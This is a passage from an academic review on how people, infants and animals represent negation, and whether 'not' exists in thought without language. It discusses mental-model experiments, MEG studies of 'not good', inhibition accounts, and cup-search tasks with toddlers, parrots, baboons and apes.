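"Or" works the other way round. "Pat entered the room or she saw Viv" leaves open three possibilities, or two if people take "or" to rule out both being true. Denying it leaves only one, "neither", which is the first possibility people think of. The theory therefore predicts that "and" is easier than "or" in a positive statement and harder in a denial.

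Rips's PSYCOP makes the opposite prediction for denials. One rule takes it from "not (P and Q)" to "not P or not Q" in a single step. To get from "not (P or Q)" to "not P and not Q", it has to derive "not P", derive "not Q" and join them, which takes three steps. It has no rule for the denial of "if P then Q", because Rips thought the logician's answer, "P and not Q", was unintuitive.

In the first experiment, 22 people read statements about Bob's clothes, for example that he denied having worn a yellow shirt and blue pants one Monday. They chose every possible outfit from a list of four. In the second, 21 people put denials into their own words. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, counting either reading of "or" as correct in positive statements.

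| Statement | Possibilities, when affirmed | Possibilities, when denied | Chose the right outfits, affirmed | Chose the right outfits, denied | Worded the denial correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 3 | 86% | 18% | 0% |
| If A then B | 3 | 1 | 45% | 14% | 28% |
| A or B | 2 or 3 | 1 | 68% | 86% | 67% |

People found it much easier to deny "or" than "and", as the theory of mental models predicts and PSYCOP does not. They often took the denial of "and" to mean "neither". When told that Bob denied wearing a yellow shirt and blue pants, 45% of people thought the only possibility was that he wore neither. When people had to deny that Mary likes espresso and enjoys biscotti, they said in 66% of cases that she likes neither. Counting "she doesn't like espresso" as a correct denial of the whole raises the score for "and" only to 14%.

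These people wrongly applied "not" to each part instead of to the combination. The result is a contrary of the original statement, because both are false if Mary likes only one of the two. People made a similar mistake with "if". In the first experiment, 59% took the denial of "if A then B" to mean "if A then not B", negating only the "then" clause. On its face, this is evidence against an operator that works on whole propositions regardless of their length.

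A defender of rules could repair PSYCOP by adding a direct rule from "not (P or Q)" to "neither P nor Q". English has the phrase "neither... nor" for this, so people might well have learned such a rule. However, a missing or unreliable rule for "and" should leave people without an answer, but most gave the same wrong answer. The theory of mental models explains why they chose that one.

The word "deny" may have encouraged this error, though. Someone who denies taking the money and hiding the receipt usually means that they did neither. Khemlani and colleagues had a good reason to choose the word, since people in their preliminary studies performed almost at chance when asked what was impossible given the "negation" of a statement. But denial in conversation has conventions that logical negation lacks. A version with "it is not true that he wore both" would show whether people have trouble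 with negation itself or with the instruction. The samples are also small. Each person in the first experiment judged one statement of each kind, so the 18% who were right about "and" were four people.

Other psychologists have found results that fit the same theory. *Mental Models for the Negation of Conjunctions and Disjunctions* tested the theory's prediction that working memory load affects people's wrong answers as well as their right ones. In *Chronometrical Evidence Supports the Model Theory of Negation*, Macbeth, Crivello and colleagues (2017) looked at how long people take to understand such negations and concluded that the times support the theory.

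The theory that people reason with mental models conflicts with the claim that they reason by rules of inference, but it implies something close to the claim that thoughts have symbolic structure. When Khemlani and colleagues write out the model in which Pat did not enter the room, they use a sign for "not". They explain that the letters in their diagrams are only a convenience, because people build models of the world. Still, a model in which Pat stayed outside has to differ from one that doesn't represent Pat at all, which is the difference between an explicit negation and a missing record. The process of finding every situation that conflicts with a statement also depends on the statement's structure.

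### Quick judgements of good and bad

Some psychologists think the mind has a fast system that works by association and cannot handle "not". Roland Deutsch, Fritz Strack and Bertram Gawronski defended a version of this view in *At the Boundaries of Automaticity* (2006). They asked people to judge many positive and negative words, with and without a negation. With practice, people became faster overall, but the extra time they needed for negated words did not shrink.

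They also used evaluative priming, in which people see one word briefly and then classify another as good or bad. A pleasant first word usually speeds up the response to a pleasant second word. If the fast system processed negation, "no luck" should act like an unpleasant word, but the negated words had the same effect as the words alone. Earlier experiments with phrases such as "not clean" and "not dirty" had given the same result, whether or not the phrases appeared long enough for people to notice them. Deutsch and colleagues concluded that people need deliberate reasoning to apply "not".

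Later work by the same group suggests that this conclusion, which would fit the proposal that only slow thinking uses rules, is too strong. Instead of classifying a second word, people judged whether an unfamiliar Chinese character was pleasant, and tried not to let the preceding phrase influence them. The phrase still influenced them, and this time they took the "not" into account, quickly and without meaning to. They no longer did so reliably when they had to remember a long number at the same time.

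A purely associative account does not easily explain this result. If "no luck" only activates "luck", it should make the character seem pleasant in both tasks. People may have learned a separate association for each familiar phrase, as they surely have for "no problem", but that would not explain why memorising a number interferes. The interference suggests that people combine the "not" with the word at the time, and that this uses working memory. It also means that fast thinking can use working memory, as Conway-Smith and West hold.

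Evidence from words that people cannot consciously see is also mixed. Simon van Gaal and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp while showing people sequences of words, some of them hidden. The recordings suggested that the brain combined "not" with the word after it even when people reported seeing neither, although later grammatical processing required awareness.

What people remember of a negation may depend on whether the negated word has an opposite. Mayo, Schul and Burnstein (2004) contrast two ways to store the information that someone is not guilty. A listener can store "innocent", which leaves no "not" to forget. Or the listener can store "guilty" with a tag that marks it as false. A listener who later forgets the tag will remember an innocent person as guilty. The tag is the only option when no suitable opposite comes to mind.

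Such mistakes suggest that people reason poorly, but they also support the view that thoughts have constituents. A person can forget the "not" and keep the rest only if the two were stored as separable parts. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues count this kind of independent loss as a sign of a language of thought. Someone who turned "not guilty" into "innocent" would have no separate "not" to forget, so these mistakes may be the best evidence that people store one.

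### Reading "not good"

Button presses record only the end of a decision. In *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024) tried to follow people's interpretation as it developed. Participants read phrases such as "really good" and "really not good" one word at a time, and moved a cursor to show where the meaning lay on a scale, such as bad to good. The 12 adjectives formed six pairs of opposites, and each person saw 504 phrases.

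Among the 78 participants in the analysis, the cursor began to move towards "good" about 0.3 seconds after "good" appeared in a phrase without "not". When the phrase contained "not", the cursor still drifted towards "good" between 0.45 and 0.58 seconds and turned towards "bad" only from 0.7 seconds. A second group of 55 people, who received no feedback on their ratings, showed the same drift between 0.4 and 0.65 seconds and turned after 0.91 seconds.

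This evidence for an early positive interpretation is stronger than the evidence against one from Huette and colleagues' mouse experiment, because here the scale was present from the start and the cursor could reveal an early mistake. But bare phrases such as "not good" lack the context that makes a negation useful, and in other studies that context removed the delay.

People never moved the cursor as far towards "bad" for "not good" as they did for "bad", and they varied more in where they put the negated phrases. Zuanazzi and colleagues call this mitigation, as opposed to inversion, in which "not good" would mean "bad". It isn't evidence against a logical operator, because good and bad are contraries, and a film can be neither. Suppose someone counts 7 to 10 on a ten-point scale as good and 1 to 4 as bad. "Not good" then covers 1 to 6. That range is wider than the range for "bad", and its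 midpoint is 3.5 rather than 2.5. So a person who applied "not" with perfect logic would also place "not good" nearer the centre and less consistently.

### What the brain recordings show

In a separate experiment, Zuanazzi and colleagues recorded the brains of 26 people with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that active neurons produce. The adjectives at the low end of their scales were "bad", "cool", "quiet" and "dark", and their opposites at the high end were "good", "warm", "loud" and "bright". After each phrase, participants saw a number on a scale from 0 to 8 and said whether it matched the phrase's meaning.

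The researchers trained a program to classify from the recordings whether a person had just read a low or a high adjective, using only phrases without "not". They then tested it on phrases with "not". It did better than chance at several points between 130 and 550 milliseconds after the adjective appeared. If the brain had turned "not bad" into something like "good", the program would have classified low adjectives as high ones and done worse than chance. If "not" had turned the adjective into something off the scale, the program would have done no better than chance. During that period, then, the brain seemed to represent the "bad" in "not bad" in much the same way as "bad" on its own.

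To test whether "not" affected the adjective, they trained another program on both kinds of phrase. It was less accurate for the negated phrases, and they interpret this as a sign that "not" weakens the representation of the adjective. The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The difference was significant only from 130 to 190 milliseconds, with a p-value of 0.04, and was not significant after half a second. The program may also have been less accurate because the brain's response to negated phrases varied more from one occasion to the next, rather than because it was weaker.

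The finding that holds up best is that "bad" stays recognisable in the brain recordings after "not". This fits the classicist view, because a thought built from NOT and BAD has to contain BAD. Zuanazzi and colleagues could also tell from the recordings whether a phrase contained "not" for up to 720 milliseconds after the adjective, at least in phrases with two words before the adjective, such as "really not bad". So the brain was carrying information about "not" and the adjective at the same time, but it would also do so if it had registered the two words and not yet combined them. Part of the program's success could also come from the brain's response to how the words look, though Zuanazzi and colleagues chose adjectives with varied spellings and think the effect lasts too long to be purely visual.

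The MEG recordings, unlike the cursor, never showed a move towards the opposite meaning. Zuanazzi and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain this, since participants in the MEG experiment did not have to commit to an interpretation until the number appeared, 1.85 seconds after the adjective. They also tested only contraries, and the brain might process pairs such as "dead" and "alive", which have nothing in between, differently.

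English also puts "not" before the adjective, so a reader knows that a negation is coming. Turkish marks a verb's negation after the verb, although a speaker's gestures and intonation can signal it earlier. *Multimodal integration supports neural processing of grammatical negation*, a 2026 study, used scalp recordings to examine how Turkish speakers process these signals alone and together. Such comparisons matter for the two-step account because, if people do represent the positive meaning first, they might have no choice in languages where the word for what is denied comes before the negation.

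### Negation as a way of stopping

Zuanazzi and colleagues suggest that "not" weakens a meaning through the brain's general system for inhibition, which also stops movements. They looked at beta waves, brain rhythms of about 12 to 30 cycles per second that tend to be stronger when people hold back an action. These waves were stronger for phrases with "not", mainly over left-brain areas involved in movement and touch, even though none of the adjectives described an action.

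That is suggestive, but beta waves also change with attention, surprise, memory and grammar, so a change in them does not by itself show inhibition. A more direct test is to have people read sentences during a go/no-go task, in which they press a button for one signal and hold still for another. *The body in language, the language beyond the body* (Arbib and Cuccio, 2026) describes an experiment that did this with positive and negative sentences. Negative sentences reduced a slower brain rhythm that normally accompanies stopping, but only on trials where people had to hold still. The effect was the same for sentences about bodily actions and for sentences about mental ones, such as wishing for a surprise.

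Arbib and Cuccio connect this with how children learn negation. Young children often hear "no" and "don't" from adults who want to stop them doing something dangerous, so they may first learn negation as a signal to stop. Arbib and Cuccio doubt that the stopping system is involved in every use of negation. For example, they do not expect it to help people understand that the number of primes is not finite, though nobody has tested this.

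Experiments on following instructions show the same pull towards the forbidden action. *Implementation and recognition of novel negatively instructed stimulus-response rules* (Baumann and Ruge, 2025) reports that, in earlier scalp recordings, people told "not right" briefly prepared a movement to the right before the correct one. In another experiment, people's fingers tended to veer towards the response the instruction had ruled out, and extensive practice did not remove the difficulty.

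Practice does not eliminate the delay in responding to "not right", which is awkward for ACT-R. The theory merges rules that often fire in succession, so people who repeatedly turn "not right" into "left" should end up with a rule that goes straight from the command to the movement. Deutsch and colleagues found that the same delay persisted despite practice in judgements of good and bad. A defender of ACT-R could say that the word "right" sets off a much older habit, which competes with the new rule however well people have learned it. That may be true, but the remaining delay would then come from the word "right" and would no longer measure how long negation takes.

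The brain could carry out part of negation through inhibition, but inhibition alone cannot distinguish a denied thought from one that never occurred. Something else has to record the denial, and the lingering trace of "not" in the MEG recordings is one candidate.

Suppression also has a problem with scope. If "not" weakened everything it applied to, then denying "red and round" would weaken both "red" and "round", and the result would be closer to "neither" than to "not both". Most people made this mistake when Khemlani and colleagues asked them to put the denial of an "and" statement into words. Nobody has shown that inhibition causes the mistake, and the theory of mental models also explains it. But some people got the answer right when they only had to choose the possible outfits, so adults must have some way to negate a combination as a whole.

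### Slow operators and graded codes

People take an extra half-second on a negative sentence, which could be because they apply an operator slowly, simulate two scenes or wait for a network to settle. Quick understanding is ambiguous too, because a person who understands "not dangerous" at once may have applied an operator quickly or may have learned to read the phrase as "safe".

A graded code can still give exact answers. Suppose that "good" has an activation of 0.8 and that "not" cuts it by three quarters, to 0.2. A person who calls a film good whenever the activation is above 0.5 will give the logically correct answer every time, though nothing in the system reversed a truth value. Double negation can distinguish this process from an operator, because an operator turns "not not good" back into "good", while a second cut lowers the activation to 0.05.

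Zuanazzi and colleagues included "not not" among their phrases. In the group that received no feedback, it produced a different pattern of cursor movements from the other negatives, so they left it out of the analysis of how interpretations changed over time. As they note, the combination is rare in ordinary language, and readers may take it for a mistake or for emphasis. "It is not true that the film was not good" would be a fairer test of double negation, if people had time to read it.

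Their materials also contain a useful comparison between "really not good" and "not really good". The words are the same, but in "not really good" the "not" applies to "really good", so a fairly good film could fit the description. Their main analyses group both phrases with the others that contain "not". An experiment designed around this contrast could show when the brain registers what "not" applies to, whereas comparing "good" with "not good" shows only that the brain registers the word "not".

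A third approach tests whether people keep the "not" in a rule as they use it. Baumann and Ruge gave people rules such as "if you see 'castle', do not press the middle button", in a task with three buttons. People who keep the negative rule and work out the answer each time should switch freely between the other two buttons, while people who have replaced it with a positive rule, such as "if you see 'castle', press the left button", should keep pressing the same one. A change of button would give some indication of what a person had stored, which a slow response would not.

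None of these tests would distinguish a "not" in thought from the word "not" in a sentence. Every participant in this research had used the word since childhood, and each read or heard a negation or saw a colour that stood for one. They might have applied an operator because their thoughts contain one, or because they were keeping an English sentence in mind.

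## Whether negation occurs in thought without language

Infants and animals can't be thinking in English sentences, so studying them can help show whether negation occurs in thought without the word "not". If a baby or a baboon can think that a toy is not in a box, negation doesn't depend on language, and a symbol for it may be inborn. If children instead acquire negation along with language, adults may still have a mental "not", but it could come from learning to talk, so it would be weak evidence for an inborn symbolic architecture.

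Researchers can't ask these subjects what they think, so they watch where the subjects search and look. Most of the experiments test disjunctive syllogism, the inference about the lost key.

### Two cups

In 2004 the psychologist Josep Call gave apes a test in which an experimenter hides food in one of two cups, shows the animal that one cup is empty, and lets it choose. At least some apes, monkeys, dogs, ravens, crows and grey parrots go to the other cup. *The emergence of reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism in early childhood* (Mody and Carey, 2016) found that toddlers do too. Twenty-four children aged 23 months watched an adult hide a ball in one of two buckets and then show them that one bucket was empty. The children went to the other bucket on 78.5% of trials, without any training.

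Mody and Carey describe three ways to pass:

- The child thinks "it is in A or B", learns that it is not in A, and concludes that it must be in B.
- The child thinks "maybe it is in A" and "maybe it is in B" as two unrelated thoughts. Seeing that A is empty removes the first, and the child tries B because the ball might be there.
- The child has no view about where the ball is, avoids the empty bucket, and goes to the only other one.

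Only the first uses "or" and reaches a new conclusion. All three require the child to register that the ball is not in A, but the child might do this without a "not" that can attach to any thought. Mody and Carey suggest that the child might cross out one possibility, or have the positive thought that A is empty.

### Four cups in two pairs

Mody and Carey therefore hid two stickers among four cups, one in each pair (A and B, C and D). An adult opened an empty cup, and the child chose from the rest. If A is empty, B must contain a sticker, while C and D each have an even chance. A child who makes this inference should choose B, but one who merely avoids the empty cup, or thinks of every cup as a "maybe", has no reason to prefer B and should pick it a third of the time.

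The children, 24 in each age group, practised with three cups. One sticker went into a single cup and the other into one of a pair, so the single cup was certain to hold a sticker and choosing it required no inference. An adult took some of the practice turns and explained why she had picked the certain cup.

| Age | Chose the certain cup in practice | Chose the certain cup in the test |
|---|---|---|
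| 2½ | 47% | 36% |
| 3 | 60% | 58% |
| 4 | 71% | 64% |
| 5 | 72% | 76% |

The youngest children almost never chose the empty cup, but they chose among the other three at random. Mody and Carey suggest that four cups may have overloaded the children's memory, or that the children may have lacked the concept "or", a word that children do not say until they are about three. Neither explanation fully covers Chan and Ganea's finding that even two-and-a-half-year-olds did better than chance when they learned from a negative sentence which cup was empty. The children still had to remember four cups and represent an "or", so the spoken "not" may have helped them to combine the two pieces of information.

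This is a stricter test of "or" than of "not". Suppose a child follows the rule "if one cup of a pair is empty, the sticker is in the other". This could be a production rule, and its condition is a positive fact about a cup. The rule would give the right answer every time, but it would help only with thoughts about containers.

### Other ways to choose the right cup

Brian Leahy and Carey have proposed that young children and animals make one guess about where something is and treat it as a fact, rather than keeping two possibilities in mind. In the four-cup test, such a child guesses a location for each sticker. On seeing that A is empty, the child switches to B if the guess for the first pair was A, and keeps the guess if it was already B. Either way, the child now thinks B and one cup from the other pair contain stickers, and so picks B half of the time.

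By that standard, only the five-year-olds in Mody and Carey's study clearly beat chance, not the three- and four-year-olds. The proposal also fits the youngest children's 47% in the practice trials, but it fits their 36% in the test less well, since 36% is closer to a third than to a half.

Another shortcut is to choose the neighbour of whichever cup the adult has just opened. Jones and Call (2025), in *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task*, describe a version of the test in which this shortcut fails. A sock puppet chooses first and sometimes wins a sticker. When it does, the other cup in that pair must be empty, so the child should switch to the other pair. Children do not reliably do so until about five. They must infer "it is not in B" from "it was in A", which is a negative conclusion, whereas the standard test requires only a positive one.

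Mody and Carey also acknowledge that children might choose B because it is more likely than the others to contain a sticker, without concluding that it must. But children of three and over chose the certain cup about as often in the test as in practice trials, where they had seen the sticker go in. This is evidence that they did conclude that B must contain a sticker.

### Parrots, baboons and apes

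Grey parrots have produced the best results of any animal. In *Logical reasoning by a Grey parrot*, Pepperberg, Gray and colleagues (2018), including Mody and Carey, gave the three-cup and four-cup tests to a parrot named Griffin. In an account for Lafeber, a bird-food company, the researchers reported that he did somewhat better than five-year-olds. A parrot that made single guesses would have chosen the certain cup only half the time. In *A test of inference by exclusion in grey parrots (Psittacus erithacus)*, Pepperberg and Hartsfield (2025) repeated the study with other birds. According to a later article for Lafeber, all three matched or beat five-year-olds, so Griffin was not simply an exceptional parrot.

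The researchers claim only that their data are consistent with Griffin fully understanding "or" and "not". In the standard version of the four-cup test, a parrot could also succeed by choosing the cup next to the empty one.

Monkeys and apes have done less well. Jones and Call describe an experiment with nine olive baboons, four of which passed the preliminary tests. Three of the four reliably stayed with the same pair after finding an empty cup. After finding food, when they should have switched to the other pair, they chose at random.

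Chimpanzees showed a different pattern in a study by Engelmann and colleagues. After seeing that one cup in a pair was empty, they stayed with that pair on 48% of trials, and after seeing that it was full, they switched to the other pair on 85%. Random choice would give 33% and 67%. The researchers think that chimpanzees use what they learn about one cup to adjust how likely they think food is in the other, but do not treat any cup as certain. Chimpanzees that made a single guess about each pair would show much the same pattern. After seeing one piece of food removed, such a chimpanzee would have only its guess about the other pair left, so it should nearly always switch.

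Jones and Call tested 19 apes of four species. When the experimenter opened the first cup, the apes stayed with the same pair on 40% of trials after an empty cup and switched pairs on 69% after a full one, only slightly better than chance. One young orangutan did far better when she opened both cups herself. She switched pairs on 8% of trials after an empty cup and on about 90% after a full one.

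The orangutan might have been reasoning, or she might have followed the rule "if you win, switch; if you lose, stay". To find out, Jones and Call added trials in which they put both pieces of food in the same pair. An ape that found food should then stay with that pair, but one that followed the rule would switch. The orangutan made some of the mistakes that the rule predicts. When the two kinds of trial were mixed, the nine apes from the first experiment no longer succeeded on ordinary trials, and neither did six chimpanzees new to the test. Both groups adjusted their choices in the right direction in the added trials but made many mistakes. Jones and Call conclude that great apes cannot solve the four-cup test by logic, though they allow that the changing procedure may have been too much for the apes to keep track of.

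Chimpanzees did better in an earlier study by Jones and Call, *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*. A chimpanzee chose one of two cups, and the experimenter showed it what was in the other cup before discarding that cup. The chimpanzee could then keep its own unopened cup or take a half-sized piece of food instead. It took the half-sized piece more often after seeing food in the discarded cup. Avoiding empty cups cannot explain this, because the chimpanzee had to draw a conclusion about the cup it had chosen. But it could do so without the thought "the food is not in here", by keeping track of a single piece of food. Once it had seen that piece removed, it had no reason to expect food in its own cup.

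### A snake, a ball and a cup

Infants too young to search for hidden objects can be tested with films. *Precursors of logical reasoning* (Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which a screen hid two objects, such as a snake and a ball, whose tops looked the same. A cup went behind the screen and came out with one of them, with only its top showing. The snake then appeared briefly from behind the screen. The snake was therefore not in the cup, so the ball had to be.

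Infants of 12 and 19 months looked longer when the cup turned out to contain a snake. They may have worked out that it held the ball, but they might also have been puzzled to see two snakes when they remembered a snake and a ball. They looked longer at impossible endings even when they had known all along which object was in the cup.

Better evidence comes from how the infants responded when the snake appeared. In films where the contents of the cup were still unknown, their pupils dilated more and their eyes moved more from the screen to the cup. Infants who showed these responses more strongly also looked longer at the impossible endings. Adults who watched similar films responded in the same way. *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* reports a later experiment in which infants also used their conclusion about a hidden object to learn which object a person preferred.

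These results are good evidence that infants infer what is in the cup. Jasbi (2019) argued that they could do so by tracking objects, without "or" or "not". McDermott-Hinman and Feiman, in *The development of negation in language and thought*, set out an explanation of this kind:

1. The infant remembers one snake and one ball.
2. The infant sees that the cup contains something, but does not wonder which object it is.
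3. The snake appears, so the infant knows where the snake is.
4. That leaves one object without a place (the ball) and one place with an unidentified object (the cup). The infant matches them.

On this account, the infant never considers the possibility that the snake is in the cup, so never rejects it. Adults could watch the film in the same way, so the similarity between infants and adults does not count against the account. *Seeing inferences*, a study that showed adults the same kind of film, accepts that viewers might represent the cup's contents either as "snake or ball" or as an unspecified x. If infants use an x, the experiment is better evidence for variables, which are central to Marcus's version of the symbolic view, than for negation.

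Other tests suggest that infants struggle to use negative information until later. McDermott-Hinman and Feiman describe a study in which infants saw that one of two buckets was empty, or that one of two blocks did not make a box light up. In both tasks, 15-month-olds chose at random, 17-month-olds did better than chance, and 19-month-olds did better still. Improvement at similar ages in two different tasks is weak evidence that infants acquire a general ability at this point, because many unrelated abilities also improve between 15 and 19 months.

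Another study they describe shows how a simpler rule can look like negation. Fourteen-month-olds saw a card with a shape on it between two others, one matching and one not. They learned to look at the card that did not match, which seems to require a rule such as "look for the one that is not the same". The researchers then turned both outer cards over and briefly showed only one of them. If it matched, the infants looked at the other card. If it did not match, they should have looked at it under that rule, but they looked at both cards equally often. They had learned to avoid a match, and had no rule about things that differ. Pigeons behave the same way. Like a baby's refusal of a spoon, this behavior does not require a thought with "not" in its content.

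### The word and the concept

Children could have a concept of negation before they know a word for it. McDermott-Hinman and Feiman therefore distinguish being able to think that something is not so from learning which words express this.

Two thirds of parents of English-speaking children say that their child uses "no" by 17 months, but at that age it mostly expresses refusal. To test whether children understand "no" and "not" as denials, researchers hid a toy and gave a spoken clue. At 20 months, children found the toy when they heard "it's in the bucket". They could not reliably find it from "it's not in the bucket", or from "no" in answer to a question about the bucket, until 27 months. In a similar study, children succeeded at 24 months. In each study, children came to understand "no" and "not" as denials at the same age, although they start to say "no" much earlier.

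Children seem to be slow to learn "no" and "not" as words for denial. They might not yet have the concept, or they might know too little of the language to work out that these words express it. To test whether the second explanation could be enough, researchers showed adults silent videos of parents talking to children and asked them to guess a missing word. The adults guessed "no" more than half of the time when a parent had used it to forbid something, but only 10% of the time when a parent had used it to deny something. Nobody guessed "not". With subtitles for the other words, they got more than half of the denials right. These adults already had the concept, but they usually needed the rest of the sentence to recognise the word.

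In a second study, researchers followed eight children who were adopted into English-speaking homes between the ages of two and a half and five and a half. Most had probably learned to express negation in their first language. Yet in English they progressed from refusals to denials in the same way as much younger children whose sentences were the same length. So a toddler who says "no" only to refuse things may already be able to think that something is not so. But the sample was small, and neither study shows that toddlers have the concept of negation, only that the delay can be explained without assuming they lack it.

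If toddlers do have to build the concept, they might start from contraries, such as "in the drawer" and "in the coat", which can't both be true of the key. McDermott-Hinman and Feiman suggest that a child could get from contraries to negation by grouping every contrary of a thought together:

not p = the set of all q such that q is contrary to p

The key is not in the drawer if it is in the coat, on the table or anywhere else that rules out its being in the drawer. To understand negation this way, the child must be able to think about contraries in general, meaning any claims p and q that cannot both be true. The child would therefore need variables before negation.

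Alternatively, children might build the concept of negation out of refusal and absence. English uses "no" for refusal, absence and denial, which could prompt a child to look for what the three have in common. Tagalog has a different word for each. If children learning Tagalog master its word for denial earlier than children learning English master the use of "no" for denial, they are unlikely to be building the concept out of the other two. Nobody has yet made this comparison.

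### Toddlers who are learning to talk

Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda (2024), in *A Continuity in Logical Development*, tested 36 toddlers aged 2.3 to 3.2 years. Whether the toddlers were learning a new word, learning a fact about a person or working out who had won a race, they considered and rejected the alternatives before settling on an answer. A general rule of inference would produce the same strategy in three unrelated settings. However, the youngest were about 27 months old, and children understand "not" by that age, so the experiment can't show whether toddlers reason this way without language.

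The same problem affects *Three-Year-Old Children Can Reason via Disjunctive Syllogism*, in which 73 children worked out which of two gumball machines to use. The study concludes that children develop this ability before they understand words for logical concepts. They may develop it before they understand "or", but three-year-olds have already understood "not" for months.

*Logical thought and logical words* (2026) tests whether practice without words helps children to understand a logical word. In one experiment, 24 three-year-olds watched scenes like the one with the snake and the ball, and named the object in the cup correctly on 88% of trials. They then saw three objects, heard a sentence such as "The object is the car or the ball", and named one of the two objects in the sentence on 89% of trials. Another 24 children had practised on scenes that showed what was in the cup, so they had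 nothing to infer. They named one of the two objects on only 75% of trials, which was not reliably more than the 67% expected from guessing.

This is evidence that reasoning can help with language, as well as the reverse. But it concerns "or", and among children who had narrowed the choice to two objects, both groups were equally good at ruling one out. The object-tracking explanation could also apply to the practice scenes. They may have taught children to keep two objects in mind, which would help with "or" even if no logic was involved.

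### Can baboons learn a sign for "not"?

Researchers can only guess at the structure of an animal's thought from experiments on search. Dautriche, Buccola and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence for compositionality in baboons*, tried to teach baboons a sign that reverses the meaning of other signs.

In their first experiment, each baboon saw a cue on a touch screen and then chose between two objects for a food reward. For some cues, the correct object resembled the cue, so a yellow circle meant "choose yellow". For others, the correct object differed from the cue, so a yellow circle meant "choose what is not yellow". For a third kind, the link was arbitrary, so a yellow circle might mean "choose a certain shape". The baboons needed an average of 17 blocks of 16 trials to learn the first kind, 53 for the second and 87 for the third. A negative link was therefore easier to learn than an arbitrary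 one. But each set had only two colours, so "not yellow" picked out the same objects as "purple".

The second experiment used three shapes and a separate sign. A plain shape meant "choose the same shape", and the shape with four white crosses around it meant "choose one of the others". Six baboons learned this, extended it to a new shape, and then learned it again with colours. The researchers then introduced a new colour and swapped the rules, so that crosses meant "same" and no crosses meant "different". The baboons had needed 72 blocks to learn a new shape under the original rule, but needed an average of 226 under the reversed rule, which three of the six never learned.

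If the baboons had memorised each picture separately, it is hard to see why the reversal was so difficult. Dautriche and colleagues conclude that the baboons had learned how the crosses changed a cue's meaning. They acknowledge that the crosses could mean "different from" rather than "not", and that baboons' preference for objects that look like the cue might explain part of the result.

In *Testing semantic compositionality in baboons (Papio papio) through relearning and generalization*, Reboul, Claidière and colleagues (2025), including two of the 2022 researchers, tested whether baboons could respond correctly to new pictures from the start. This was a harder test than measuring how quickly they learned the pictures. The baboons failed in all three experiments. In the second, they had to match by colour unless a sign told them to choose the other object. With familiar pictures, they were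 right about 85% of the time without the sign and 61% with it. With new pictures, these figures fell to about 56% and 38%, so the baboons tended to match by colour whether or not the sign was there.

In a fourth experiment, which returned to the earlier method, baboons again learned faster when the sign kept its meaning. None of the seven that faced a reversal learned the new rule in the time allowed. Reboul and colleagues could not tell whether the baboons had memorised each combination, had learned the rule but needed more training to extend it, or had been distracted by the new pictures.

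This failure weakens the baboon evidence on the point classicists most need, because the argument from negation starts from people's ability to negate a thought the first time they have it. A "not" that has to be learned again for each new picture does not explain that ability. The experiments also did not test scope, since the sign always applied to a single picture and there was nothing else for it to leave out. Attempts to teach apes a sign for "not" have also had little success. In the 1970s David Premack gave three chimpanzees a plastic token for it, and only one learned to use it, and only partly.

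### Adults whose words are busy

Another way to study thought without language is to keep adults from using language. Nordmeyer and de Villiers (2019), in *To be or not to be*, showed students pairs of photographs: a dog with food in its bowl and a dog with an empty bowl, a lamp that was on and a lamp that was off, a girl reading and a girl looking away from her book. After three seconds, a cartoon foot squashed the negative picture. Nobody told the students what the squashed pictures had in common. Students who worked it out should look at the negative picture before the foot arrived.

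Half of the students also had to repeat a recording of George Orwell's *1984* aloud as they heard it, which makes it hard to use words for anything else. Others did the same task with a different concept, natural things as opposed to manufactured ones. The table gives the average time they spent looking at each picture before the foot appeared.

| Concept | Repeating speech? | Picture about to be squashed | Other picture |
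|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | No | 1.53 seconds | 1.14 seconds |
| Negation | Yes | 1.24 seconds | 1.24 seconds |
| Natural things | No | 1.53 seconds | 1.08 seconds |
| Natural things | Yes | 1.38 seconds | 1.13 seconds |

Students who were free to use language picked out negation without instructions, but those who were repeating speech did not, though they could still pick out natural things. Nordmeyer and de Villiers think this supports the idea that a general concept of negation needs some kind of linguistic structure.

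The comparison between the two concepts is weaker than the table suggests. When Nordmeyer and de Villiers analysed both tasks together, they found no significant difference in how much repeating speech affected the two tasks. Each group had 17 to 27 students, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, but it can't show that one exists. Natural things may also be easier to recognise by sight.

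Even a clear difference would not show what role the words played. Seeing what an empty bowl and a reluctant reader have in common requires more than the ability to think that the bowl has no food in it. A student might have each negative thought without words and still need the label "not" to notice that the thoughts are alike. The experiment therefore tests whether people can recognise negation as a category, which they might find hard without language even if they used a mental "not" all the time.

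### Carey against Cesana-Arlotti

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues expect the six marks of a language of thought, including logical operators, to occur together even in creatures that do not speak. In *Do nonlinguistic creatures deploy mental symbols for logical connectives in reasoning?*, Carey (2023) accepts that some animal and infant thinking has some of these marks, but finds no good evidence that it includes disjunctive syllogism. Carey thinks that animals and infants who have not begun to talk probably do not make logical inferences.

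Cesana-Arlotti (2023), in *The reemergence of the language-of-thought hypothesis*, sides with Quilty-Dunn and colleagues and sees an advantage in their separating logical thinking from natural language. On this view, researchers can look for the basic operations of logic and ask where they come from without assuming that children get them from words.

Carey and Cesana-Arlotti disagree mainly about what to conclude when a simpler process could produce the same behaviour. Carey wants experiments to rule that process out before crediting a baby with "or" and "not". This is reasonable, because explanations based on simpler processes have correctly predicted some results, such as the infants' failure with the cards. But these explanations rely on several different processes: avoiding empty cups, making single guesses, tracking objects and avoiding matches. One general ability would be a neater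 explanation if the same infants passed all these tests at the same age, but nobody has checked whether they do. The parrots' results have strengthened Cesana-Arlotti's case since 2023. The baboons' failure with new pictures has strengthened Carey's, as has the apes' failure on ordinary four-cup trials when Jones and Call mixed in another kind of trial.

For "not" in particular, Carey has the better case. Most of the positive results concern choosing between two possibilities, and a subject could rule one out with a thought that contains no negation, such as "the cup is empty" or "the snake is over there". No experiment has shown infants or animals distinguishing "not red but round" from "red but not round", or putting one negation inside another.

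Even if Carey is right, language may not supply the whole of negation. Jerry Fodor argued that people learn a word by connecting it with a concept they already have. On that view, the concept "not" must be inborn even if infants cannot yet use it. Piantadosi's construction of "not" from simpler operations shows that a child who hears the word could instead build the concept, using an inborn symbolic system that contains no negation.

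## Whether language models learn negation as a general operation

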